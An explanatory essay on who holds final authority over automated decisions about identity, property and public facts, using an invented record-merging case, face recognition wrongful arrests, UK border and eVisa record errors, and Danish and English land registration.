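# Human final authority over automated decisions about identity, property and public facts

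## What does it mean for a machine to have the final say?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, property or events that officials or employees would otherwise make. The software may be a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data, or a set of fixed rules that a programmer wrote; the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) counts both. Governments and companies use such systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, whose face appears in a photograph, who holds the rights to a song and whether a pensioner is still alive. Most of these systems involve people in some way, and the dispute is over what those people have the power to do and when.

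In an invented case, two women share the name Ana Ferreira and the birth date 9 May 1971. One is a nurse. The other cannot work and lives on a disability benefit that the state pays only to people on low incomes. The benefits agency runs a program to remove duplicate entries from its database, and the program merges the two women's records into one, which now shows both a nurse's salary and a disability claim. This is a false match, a finding that two different people, or their records, are the same.

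### From a score to a stopped payment

An automated match can stop a claimant's payments through four steps that people tend to confuse. First, the program compares two records and produces a score, say 0.97, for how likely they are to describe one person. The score alone doesn't require anyone to act. A recommendation adds a proposed action, such as merging the two records. A determination is a finding about a particular person or thing that others then act on, in this case that there is only one Ana Ferreira. In enforcement, the agency acts on that finding by stopping the claimant's payments and perhaps demanding last year's back.

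Often, only a threshold that somebody chose months earlier separates the score from the determination. If the agency has set the program to merge every pair that scores above 0.95, a score of 0.97 is already a determination, even though no one has looked at either woman's file. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the same effect in hiring. An AI system ranks the applicants, a meeting draws up a shortlist from the top of the ranking, and a hiring manager makes the choice. The people in the later stages exercise real judgment, but only over candidates above the cut-off. Applicants below it are rejected on the machine's assessment alone, without any human review, even though the manager makes the final decision.

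*Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on European data protection law, points out that in a process with several stages it is unclear where "the decision" is made, and that automating an early stage can rule out some outcomes no matter how much human input comes later. Suppose a caseworker signs every termination of benefit at an agency. She opens the claimant's file, sees a nurse's salary, applies the income rule correctly and signs. She has decided how the rule applies to that salary, but nobody asked her whether the salary was the claimant's, which was the question that mattered.

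Final authority is the power to make a determination take effect, or to overturn it, without anyone else's approval. Different bodies can hold these two powers. For example, a program can put a determination into effect that only a tribunal can reverse. American administrative law has a test for finality, which the Supreme Court restated in *Hawkes* (2016, text on FindLaw). An agency's action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A bare score fails the second condition, and a proposed merger that a caseworker has yet to consider fails the first. The Court used the test to decide that a formal finding by the Army Corps of Engineers was final, so the people affected could take it to court. "Final" therefore always means final within a particular institution, and it helps to know which one.

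### Four arrangements

In the mildest arrangement, the machine only advises. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for ranking households that need humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that the system may build a queue for people to review but may not reject anyone on its own. A person judges the cases, can veto, and can check why a household is ranked where it is, because the model's weights are open to inspection. Under this kind of rule, the program puts the two Ferreiras on a list of possible duplicates. An official opens both files, finds different addresses and medical histories, and keeps them separate. If she is ill that week, nothing happens to either woman. But the queue can still deny a household aid without a rejection, if the household is at the bottom and the staff never finish the list.

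Confirmation, also known as review before effect, goes further by requiring a person to approve the machine's determination before it affects the individual. Canada requires something close to this of its federal institutions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the Canadian directive on automated decision-making as requiring specific points of human involvement, and a final decision by a human, for systems at the two highest levels of impact. The European Union document treats the moment before the output takes effect as the critical one, because an operator can still step in before it does any harm.

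How much a person can do about an automated decision depends on what the system lets her answer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact using an idea from the theory of computation. It treats the process as a program that can consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers, which here is the human. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of outcomes open, and the power to press an emergency stop does not count. In trivial monitoring, the program never makes a real query, and the human can only halt the machine. In endpoint action, it makes exactly one, at the end, and her answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. The paper's example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose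 from, or work out the journey with her from the start.

A clerk who can only choose "merge" or "cancel" is a trivial monitor. In the Ferreira case that would be enough, since cancelling leaves both women's records as they were. But Chiodo and colleagues suggest that such a passive role may be especially vulnerable to fatigue, a lack of courage or perceived authority, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Cancelling can also be the wrong answer. Suppose the nurse has a duplicate entry from an old address, and the program proposes to combine all three records. The clerk should join the nurse's two records and keep the claimant's separate, but she has no button for that. And if she approves the merger without opening the files, the decision is solely automated even though it carries her name, because nobody has meaningfully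 considered the case.

Under the third arrangement, review on appeal, the machine's determination takes effect at once and a person looks at it only if someone challenges it. (European law uses review both before and after a decision. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as requiring human review beforehand by default and afterwards, on request, where an exception applies.) The program merges the Ferreiras' records overnight. Friday's payment does not arrive, the claimant falls behind on her rent, she appeals, and six weeks later an official separates the records and pays her what she is owed. The official reaches the same answer a careful clerk would have reached before the merger, but in the meantime the claimant has lived with the effects of the mistake and has had to start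 the repair herself.

An appeal also requires someone to make it, and the European Union document notes that people do not always know an automated system has decided something about them. The nurse has lost no money yet and has no reason to complain, but her record now contains a disability claim that could look a lot like fraud.

The last case is a machine that decides with no recourse. Chiodo and colleagues would say the human is out of the loop, because the program runs without human input and nobody can intervene. An agency can end up with this arrangement without adopting it as a rule. The helpline staff may be able to read the merged record but not split it. The appeal form may require an identity number that now belongs to the merged person. The officer who hears the appeal may check the claimant's story against the same database that contains the error. She then has a formal right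 of appeal, but no one she can reach has the power to overturn the decision.

### Records that describe and records that create

Some records report a fact, while others create one. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975), by the philosopher John Searle, draws the underlying distinction for speech. It distinguishes statements, which are supposed to match the world, from declarations, which change the world to match the words. Saying "You're fired" and appointing someone chairman are both declarations. Most declarations work only inside an institution and when the speaker holds the right position in it.

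An evidential record is a statement that serves as evidence of a fact, and better evidence can outweigh it. If a population register has the wrong birth date for someone, the error doesn't change when she was born. A constitutive record is a declaration that makes something legally so when it is entered. Land registration works this way in many countries, where a buyer becomes the owner when the registrar enters her name.

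Searle also described a mixed type, which fits many official decisions better than either pure type. An umpire who calls a player out is claiming something about what happened on the field, and the claim can be false. But if the call stands on appeal, the player is out for the purposes of baseball, whatever happened. Judges do the same when they find someone guilty. Searle explained that, in practice, an argument over facts has to end at some point so that the next step, such as releasing or jailing the prisoner, can go ahead.

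The merged entry for Ana Ferreira is evidential. It does not turn two women into one, and their passports would show that there had always been two. The agency's decision to end the benefit is like an umpire's call. Although it is based on a false claim, the claimant stays off the benefit until someone with authority reinstates her.

Now suppose that the land registry takes its identities from the benefits agency, in a country where registration creates ownership. The nurse goes bankrupt. The official who collects her assets finds two homes registered to Ana Ferreira and sells both, including the claimant's. A family borrows from a bank to buy the claimant's home, and the registrar enters them as its owners. If the law protects buyers who relied on the register, the passports prove that the sale should never have happened, but the family still owns the house because the entry made them its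 owners. To undo the entry, a court or registrar would have to take the house from people who did nothing wrong, and the bank would lose its security. The alternative is to let the family keep the house and pay the claimant compensation. Correcting a constitutive record like this one may therefore mean choosing which innocent party loses, whereas an evidential record can be corrected in an afternoon by checking the files.

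### Why identity, ownership and public facts belong together

If a shop wrongly refuses someone a discount, the harm is mostly confined to the shop. Errors about who a person is, what she owns, or whether she is alive spread much further, because other institutions adopt these findings without checking them. Public facts are findings of this kind. They are facts, such as a death, a residence or an election result, that institutions and strangers act on because an accepted source records them. For example, a pension fund that receives a notice of death stops paying without checking whether the person has died.

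Institutions rely on an accepted source so that they don't each have to investigate the facts themselves, but this spreads mistakes as readily as facts. If a benefits agency merges the records of two women named Ana Ferreira, one a nurse and the other a benefits claimant, the merged record may go to the tax office, which then bills the nurse for the claimant's income. It may also go to a bank, which closes one of the women's accounts as a suspected duplicate. Even after the agency separates the records, those copies stay wrong until each institution corrects its own.

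A finding can also become harder to contest when it passes from one institution to another. The bank's staff cannot reopen the benefits agency's finding, and they may not know that a matching program produced it. So the claimant can have an effective appeal at the agency but no recourse at the bank for the same error.

*Law at the Speed of AI* sketches one proposed remedy, a system that checks where a piece of data came from whenever an AI agent uses it, even after the data has passed to another institution. This would catch tampering but not the Ferreira merger, because the record came unaltered from the benefits agency and was already wrong when the agency sent it.

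### Three demands that sound alike

People who object to all this often ask for "a human decision", and they can mean quite different things by it. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines three forms of the demand:

- a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer;
- a right to opt out of machine decision in favour of a human decision-maker;
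- a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision.

*From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) lists Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the governments that have endorsed some form of a right to human decision. It traces the idea to a French statute of 1978, which banned sole reliance on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct. A European directive later adopted a version of this rule, but gave individuals a right to opt out instead.

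The choice between them matters a good deal for Ana Ferreira. A right to contest lets her appeal, but only after the payment has stopped. A right to opt out helps only if she knew about the system beforehand and used the right. Even then, if she only asked for a human to decide her benefit claim, she may get the conscientious caseworker, still working from the merged file. A ban on machines merging people's records protects both her and the nurse without either having to do anything. It is also the most expensive option, because officials must examine every suspected duplicate in the country, not just the few that somebody disputes. A strict reading of "entirely" would even forbid the program from listing likely duplicates for them, which would rule out the advisory arrangement too.

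People also have different motives for wanting a human to decide. Someone who mainly fears errors may be content with a good appeal. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, connects the demand not to be subject to automated decisions with human dignity, the right to be treated with respect as a person. On that view, even a successful appeal comes late, because the person has already been subjected to an automated decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the motives from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right in European law has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, rather than rely only on humans in the loop.

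People disagree about what "a final decision by a person" should involve. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on AI, quotes one contributor, Anand Tamboli, who says everyone has a right to a final determination made by a person. Two others, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, want a right to human review whenever an AI system has assisted in a decision, even if a human made the final one. If a clerk approved the Ferreira merger, Tamboli's demand is arguably met, but the claimant still has nobody to complain to. Under Thomas and Miller's proposal, a second person would review the decision. *The right to human decision* observes that the line between a human decision and a machine's is not always clear, and mixed human-and-AI decision-makers will blur it further.

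## What happens when software decides who a person is?

Face recognition follows the same steps as the merger of the two Ana Ferreiras' records, from a score to a finding that somebody acts on, but it starts with a photograph instead of a name and a birth date. The software locates the face in the photograph and turns it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with one made from another photograph and produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. If the score is above a threshold the agency chose in advance, the software reports a match.

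People often misread a facial recognition score as the probability that the software has identified the right person. When the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, searched for a suspect in a car theft, the software flagged a man named Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a brief in which two civil liberties groups explain that a score measures how similar two faces appear, not the probability of identification. That probability also depends on how many other people look like the suspect and whether the database has a photograph of him at all. The two templates being compared contain no information about either. In the Reno lawsuit, a former casino guard swore that he had seen a false alert with a score of 99.7 percent or more.

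Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but makes the software more likely to miss that two photographs show the same person. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives a police setting of 0.64 and reports more false positives at 0.58 and 0.56, so a difference of a few hundredths can determine whether an officer stops someone.

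One-to-one matching checks a face against a single claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. One-to-many matching searches a database for the faces most like the one in a picture. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on algorithms that companies submit for testing, separates two ways of running a one-to-many search. For identification, the threshold, or minimum similarity score, is above zero, so a search may return no candidates. For investigation, the threshold is zero, so the search returns a list of the most similar faces in the database, however low they score. A detective who searches this way gets candidates even when the database has no photograph of the culprit.

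### Why large databases produce more false matches

A one-to-many search consists of a great many comparisons, and each is a fresh chance of error. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. At a passport gate it makes one comparison, so a stranger with someone else's passport has one chance in a million of getting through. A search of 200 million images makes 200 million comparisons and turns up about 200 false candidates. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any product.)

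If the false match rate per comparison is *f* and the database has *N* photographs, a search for someone who isn't in it returns *N* × *f* false matches on average. The probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is one in a million, that probability is 0.1% for a database of 1,000 photographs, 63% for one million, and almost 100% for 200 million.

The formula treats every comparison as independent, which is too simple, since relatives look alike and databases often hold several pictures of one person. But it can still be used in reverse to estimate roughly how accurate each comparison in a large search has to be. If at most one in a thousand searches of 12 million photographs may return a false match, the false match rate per comparison has to be around one in 12 billion.

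The best algorithms now reach that level on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* covers NIST's test of an algorithm from Idemia, a company whose software American police use. When set to allow false matches in 0.1% of searches, the algorithm missed 1.11% of the people it should have found in a database of 12 million. The article also gives a miss rate of 0.05% for a database of that size, but that figure means little without the false-match setting, which the article omits. The miss rate rose with poorer pictures, to 4.74% when the algorithm compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk and 7.50% when the face was in profile.

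One-to-one matching is also very accurate under controlled conditions. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that, in NIST's results for October and November 2026, the four leading algorithms missed 0.20% of mugshot pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons.

That threshold would be useless for a large search. Police in Florida use FACESNXT, a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. At one false match per 100,000, a search of all 40 million would bring up about 400 strangers. The mugshots in NIST's test are also front-facing booking photographs, which are usually much better than a still from a car park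 camera.

### One trial, two error rates

A police trial in Western Australia shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, officers parked marked vans with cameras at 43 locations and compared the faces of passers-by with an alert list of wanted people, missing persons, people under legal restrictions and others. The final results below come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The earlier results come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, which reports police figures. The last column is calculated by simple division.

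| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts as a share of faces | Wrong alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The police publish the share of scanned faces that were wrongly flagged, about one in 150,000, and cite it as a sign of high accuracy. That figure correctly describes the chance that someone walking past the van will be picked out by mistake. For an officer who has just received an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about one in 32.

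The two figures are so far apart because hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list. In a crowd with no listed people, every alert would be wrong, however good the software. The Perth Royal Show came a little closer to that than the trial as a whole, with 223,749 faces scanned and only 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate per face scanned, a crowd of that size would produce an estimated one or two wrong alerts, about a tenth of the 15. Nine errors are also very few to base a rate on. Eight of them fell among the first 209 alerts and only one among the last 83, so the 3.1% could easily have come out at half or twice that.

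Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to the official figure for a different reason. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that nobody will know the error rate until the 122 people arrested have been through the courts, and that if half of them were not convicted, it would be 50%. This mixes up identity and guilt. A court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, and 36 of the first 79 arrests involved outstanding warrants, where the officer mainly has to decide whether this is the person named. A bigger problem is that the police totals leave out the people on the list who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

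Police commissioner Col Blanch said that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation and some relevant questions, with no arrest and no complaint. Under the force's rules, an alert is not in itself grounds for an arrest. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) states that there are no automated decisions and that officers treat alerts as lines of enquiry. For arrests, then, this is review before effect. But officers stop the person to check the alert as part of that review, so someone wrongly flagged has already been affected by the time the officer discovers the mistake. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre similarly argues that every wrong match is a real person whom police may detain or question because of an algorithm. People can avoid the cameras only by staying out of the area.

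An officer on the street can talk to the person, which is a great advantage over a detective at a desk. Having someone compare the same two photographs again adds much less, because people also make mistakes when they compare strangers' faces. The EU's AI Act still relies on a check by two people for some face matches.

### When a match outranks a birth certificate

Talking to the person helps only if her answers can change the outcome. Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, can point a phone at someone's face and look them up with an app called Mobile Fortify. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that the app searches 200 million images. It links records from the State Department, the border agency, the FBI and individual states, and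 ICE may later add commercial databases. Within moments the officer can see the person's name, birth date, nationality and an identifying number, and whether an immigration judge has decided the person should leave the country.

ICE has told lawmakers that its facial recognition app provides a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Representative Bennie Thompson is among those who say officials made this claim. Preferring a face to a document has some merit, because an American birth certificate has no photograph and an officer can't tell from the certificate alone whether it belongs to the person holding it.

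A face match is evidence only that two pictures show the same person. The immigration status comes from the record attached to the older picture. The result can be wrong because the software found the wrong person's record, or because the right record is out of date. A citizen who isn't in the database is even worse off, because the only correct result for her is no match, and any status the app displays belongs to someone else.

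A border agency official testified that during an immigration raid in Oregon, officers scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both incorrect. Because the names contradicted each other, the app's results can't always be definitive, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. An officer who had to follow the app over any document would have had no way to choose between the names, and the woman would have had no way to correct them.

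An ICE officer still decides whether to detain someone, so a human formally has the final say. But if the officer follows the rule that lawmakers describe, showing him a birth certificate makes no difference to the result. In the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, the officer asks no real query, because every answer the person could give leads to the same outcome.

### How a lead becomes an arrest

Local police usually take the opposite position officially, that a match is only a lead. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, said he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the FACESNXT database, says that results are never "matches" and always need independent investigation. Even so, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has counted at least 15 people whom US police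 have arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The count includes only known cases, and nobody has published the number of searches to compare it with.

Jalil Richardson is one of the 15. He lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles from Jacksonville, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the suspect sold the stolen car. Police held him for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies face recognition was the deciding factor. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that detectives showed to the witness and the witness's brother.

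The ACLU explains why a witness's choice in a line-up may not be independent evidence that the software found the right person. The software picks the person in the database who most resembles the culprit. Detectives then put that person's photograph among pictures of people who resemble him, not the culprit. A witness with an honest memory of the culprit will tend to choose the face closest to it, which is the one the software picked for the same resemblance.

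Police can arrest the wrong person even when the software identifies a face correctly. A sex offender chatting online with an undercover officer in the Jacksonville area pretended to be someone else and, as proof, sent two photographs he had copied from a supermarket manager's Facebook page. The police searched FACESNXT, found the manager and arrested him without establishing that he had sent the photographs. They really were photographs of him, so even a perfect algorithm would have led to the same arrest.

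Valid identity documents don't always correct a false match either. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system matched a visitor named Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driver's licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that someone at the licensing office might have conspired to give it to him. A detective discovered the error only after the arrest, when she watched police footage of the banned man and saw that the two were different people. According to court records, she was ordered not to write a report about it.

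### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered what the US Constitution requires of an officer who relies on a match. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* recounts the allegations of the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio. On 30 August 2024 a man who called himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she or he thought the man's Texas licence was fake, and the man left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

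Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which linked it to a mugshot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. For reasons that remain unclear, Kilmer decided that the profile was Osorio's too. In the case file pictures, the two men were both Black and had facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions were all different.

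Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025, took him to Kentucky and held him until he got bail on 24 January. (A shorter account, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), puts the arrest in 2024.) A grand jury indicted him in March. In May, prosecutors dropped the case for good because he had shown he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

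The court that issued the arrest warrant could have prevented all this, since its approval was a form of review before the decision took effect. But in his sworn complaint, Kilmer said only that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that both showed the same man. He did not mention face recognition, or that his department's policy treated face recognition matches as leads, which could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

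The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person committed a crime. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless an officer obtained it through knowingly or recklessly misleading statements and there would be no probable cause without them. Judge S. Chad Meredith applied this test and found that the rest of the complaint described the crime but did not tie Osorio to it. He held that the Constitution does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

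Kilmer made two arguments that other officers are likely to repeat. First, he cited an earlier case in which the court found no unlawful arrest even though police had relied on an FBI file without checking it. Meredith replied that trusting the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI system's output, and that no one in the earlier case had accused the officer of misleading a magistrate.

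Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Osorio had cited no case declaring it unconstitutional to base probable cause on face recognition alone. But Meredith found the principle in older rulings on unreliable evidence and on reckless falsehoods in warrant applications, and he thought the violation was obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes in the street, and then swears that he used investigative tools. Meredith allowed that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either one without question.

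This is an early ruling. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision based on the written claims alone, so the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true. Kilmer could still obtain immunity if evidence shows that he did more work than Osorio alleges. The ruling also does not bar every arrest that begins with a match. Kilmer allegedly did nothing to corroborate the match and then concealed where it came from. A detective who told the court about the match and also ran a photo line-up would probably be much safer from liability, even if the line-up was tainted in the way the ACLU describes.

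Officers can win these cases at a later stage. Porcha Woodruff sued a Detroit detective, LaShauntia Oliver, over an arrest that followed a face recognition search. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan decided the case for Oliver without a trial in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued after a hearing in April 2025. ID Tech reports that the city of Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a match.

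### Wrong records with no face involved

Software can misidentify people without using a camera. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, introduced a border watch-list system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios draws its data from several sources owned by other bodies, and its users can't amend a record themselves. They have to report the error to the owner of the original data and wait for a correction.

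The Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report an incorrect record. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that, in the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests for corrections to the old team, which no longer had the power to make them. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to tell whose record was wrong. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

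These numbers count reports and records. The regulator gives no figure for how many people officers wrongly held, but it says that inaccurate information led officers to detain people for extra checks. It issued a reprimand rather than a fine, partly because of the steps the Home Office had taken since.

A border officer in this system may be sure that the traveller in front of her is not the person on the watch list. She may have the competence and evidence to decide the case, and she can let him through. But she can't change the record, so her final authority covers only this crossing, and the next officer will stop him again.

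The UK's eVisa system raises a related problem, because the employers and landlords who rely on its records have no reason to question them. Millions of paper immigration documents expired on 31 December 2024, and their holders now prove their status through an online account. The account generates a code that an employer or landlord uses to look up the person's current status.

Computer Weekly's *Home Office digital-only eVisa system could be ruled unlawful* describes two people whose records were wrong. BSC, a refugee and trafficking survivor, had an eVisa that showed her trafficking name and date of birth. JS, a vulnerable adult, had one that wrongly barred her from public funds, and she had to live on limited asylum support for months longer than she should have. Their lawyers say the Home Office corrected both records months later, after the two had gone to court.

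An eVisa ought to be an evidential record. JS was entitled to public funds whatever the screen showed, and should have been able to prove it with better evidence. But the Home Office accepts no other proof of status. When an institution refuses to consider other evidence, an evidential record works much like a constitutive one for the person it describes.

The Home Office says the rule is needed because a person's status can change. A printed document may be out of date by the time an employer sees it, while a live check shows the current status. The department adds that nobody can lose, steal or tamper with an eVisa, and that the vast majority of the more than 10 million issued have caused no problems. That may well be true, but problems with even 1% of them would affect 100,000 people. According to the claimants' lawyers, the department won't disclose how many people report errors or how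 long corrections take. As a compromise, campaigners have suggested a backup code that people could save or print, but officials had already refused in 2023 to give up real-time checks.

BSC and JS became the lead claimants in a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government policy is lawful. They argue that the law gives the home secretary discretion to accept other proof of status, and that a blanket refusal to use it is irrational. The court in Cardiff gave them permission to proceed in October 2025 and scheduled the hearing for 3 and 4 March 2026. They want some other document that people can use while the Home Office corrects a mistake. They did not ask the court to abolish eVisas or to have officials check each one by hand.

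### Where automated checks work well

Passport e-gates, the automatic barriers at many airports, already have a human fallback. The traveller puts her passport on a reader, and the software compares her face with the photograph on the passport's chip. If the two don't match, the gate stays shut and she goes to an officer, who looks at her and at the passport.

The closest of NIST's tests compares visa photographs with pictures from a border crossing. In September 2026 the leading algorithms missed 0.14% to 0.15% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). A gate that performed as well would send about 15 of every 10,000 honest travellers to an officer. Matching kiosk pictures with border photographs was much harder, and all but one of the leading algorithms missed 3.7% to 4% of genuine pairs. At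 that rate, a gate would send up to 400 of every 10,000 honest travellers to an officer.

Even 400 failures would be tolerable, because each delays the traveller by a few minutes. She has stated who she is, so the gate makes one comparison instead of millions. The officer also has more information than the software had, and can let her through at once, whatever the gate's score was.

If an e-gate falsely matches an impostor to a passport, the gate opens and he may never meet an officer. NIST's false match rates don't establish how likely this is, because an impostor borrows a passport from somebody who looks like him rather than picking one at random.

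## What happens when software decides who owns something?

Ownership depends on past agreements and records of them, so software that decides who owns something mostly compares one record with another. Nobody can tell who owns a house by looking at it, the way an officer at a passport gate can check the software's answer by looking at the traveller.

### Land registration in Denmark

Denmark used to register land rights in 82 local courts. It then moved the work to a single land registration court, which went digital on 8 September 2009. *Danish digital land registration* (Bastholm and Andersen, 2017) describes a system that runs about 200 automatic checks and registers a document in five seconds.

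Under the old system, a court employee checked whether each document met the formal legal requirements and whether it conflicted with rights already on the register. Danmarks Domstole's *Kernedokument* (2010), a design document from the Danish courts, explains how a program took over both tasks. In a sale, the parties sign the deed with digital signatures tied to their national identity numbers. The program records the time of receipt and puts the application in a queue for that property. It looks up the parties' numbers in the population and company registers and saves the names and addresses it finds. Then it runs a fixed list of checks for that type of document, including whether the seller holds the title she is selling, and registers or refuses the deed. If the program can't carry out one of the checks, a caseworker does that check instead.

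This only works if the program can interpret each part of the deed, so most of the deed must be standard fields. A person may have to handle the case if a buyer or company isn't registered in Denmark, because the program has no number to look up. Themis' *Vejledning i digital tinglysning af endelig bodeling* (2010), a guide to registering the division of a couple's property, warns that adding free text to the deed sends it to a caseworker. *Ret i underskriftsmappen* (2022), a guide from the land registration court (Tinglysningsretten), says that writing anything in the box for information to the court has the same effect.

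In all these cases, the program can't read something. None of them depends on how much money is at stake or whether the seller understood what she signed. An applicant can in effect opt out and get a human by typing a sentence in the right box. But this doesn't help an owner when someone else uses her stolen login to try to sell her house, because the thief fills in the form.

In 2024, Tinglysningsretten completed 1,780,393 applications, 87% of them automatically and 13% with a caseworker. In the first eight months of 2025, the automated share was between 86% and 89% each month, according to the court's figures. The share has changed little since 2017, when Bastholm and Andersen gave it as 88%. The court finished 99.8% of all 2024 applications within ten working days, so few of those that went to a caseworker took longer.

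The court's figures don't show how many homes changed hands without an official reviewing the transfer. The 87% is a share of all applications, most of which were mortgages (about a million), and only 138,924 were documents transferring ownership. Caseworkers handled roughly 231,000 applications that year (13% of the total), so in principle they could have handled every transfer of ownership. They almost certainly didn't, since Themis would have no reason to warn people that free text leads to manual handling if caseworkers saw every deed anyway.

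Bastholm and Andersen advise other countries making this change to expect a learning period with longer processing times, and criticism as a result. In Denmark, a group action over the system's introduction came before Østre Landsret, one of the country's high courts. Buyers, sellers and owners who had filed documents between September 2009 and the end of 2010 could join.

### Land registration in England and Wales

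HM Land Registry, which keeps the register for England and Wales, has automated much more cautiously. Ahmed (2026), in *Register changes hit 4.6 million as digital applications reach 98%*, reports that customers submitted 98% of applications digitally in the 2025/26 financial year. That figure only describes how applications arrive, and a caseworker may still have to read an application and decide whether to change the register.

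HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) reports that the registry has fully automated some simple applications, such as removing a dead owner's name, and partly automated many other types. According to Property Industry Eye's *HM Land Registry reveals progress in speed and digital transformation*, a tool that compares the documents in an application leaves caseworkers more time for complex work. Removing a name is a simple change, but when a couple own a house together, it leaves one of them as the only registered owner, and it is correct only if the other one is dead.

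People still play a central role in applications that are not automated. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* reports that in 2024/25 each full-time caseworker completed about 11 applications a day, not counting the automated ones. The registry aimed to reduce the frequency and impact of errors by 5% that year but achieved 2%. It had not collected this data before, so the result can't be compared with earlier years. Readers also can't tell from the 2% reduction whether software or caseworkers make more mistakes.

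The registry also looks for fraud. HM Land Registry reported preventing 63 fraudulent registrations in a year with 4.6 million changes to the register (*Annual Report 2025-26*, 2026). For the year before, it valued the fraudulent applications it stopped at more than £59 million (HM Land Registry, 2025). A program that approves an application because every field is correct is of limited use against fraud, since a competent fraudster will complete the form correctly.

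### Why a registered title is hard to undo

The legal text *Tinglysningens retsvirkninger* quotes two scholars, Michael Elmer and Lise Skovby, who say that people should be able to trust both what the Danish land register contains and what it leaves out. A buyer who finds no mortgage registered on a house should be able to assume there isn't one. People looked up real estate in the register about 207 million times in 2024.

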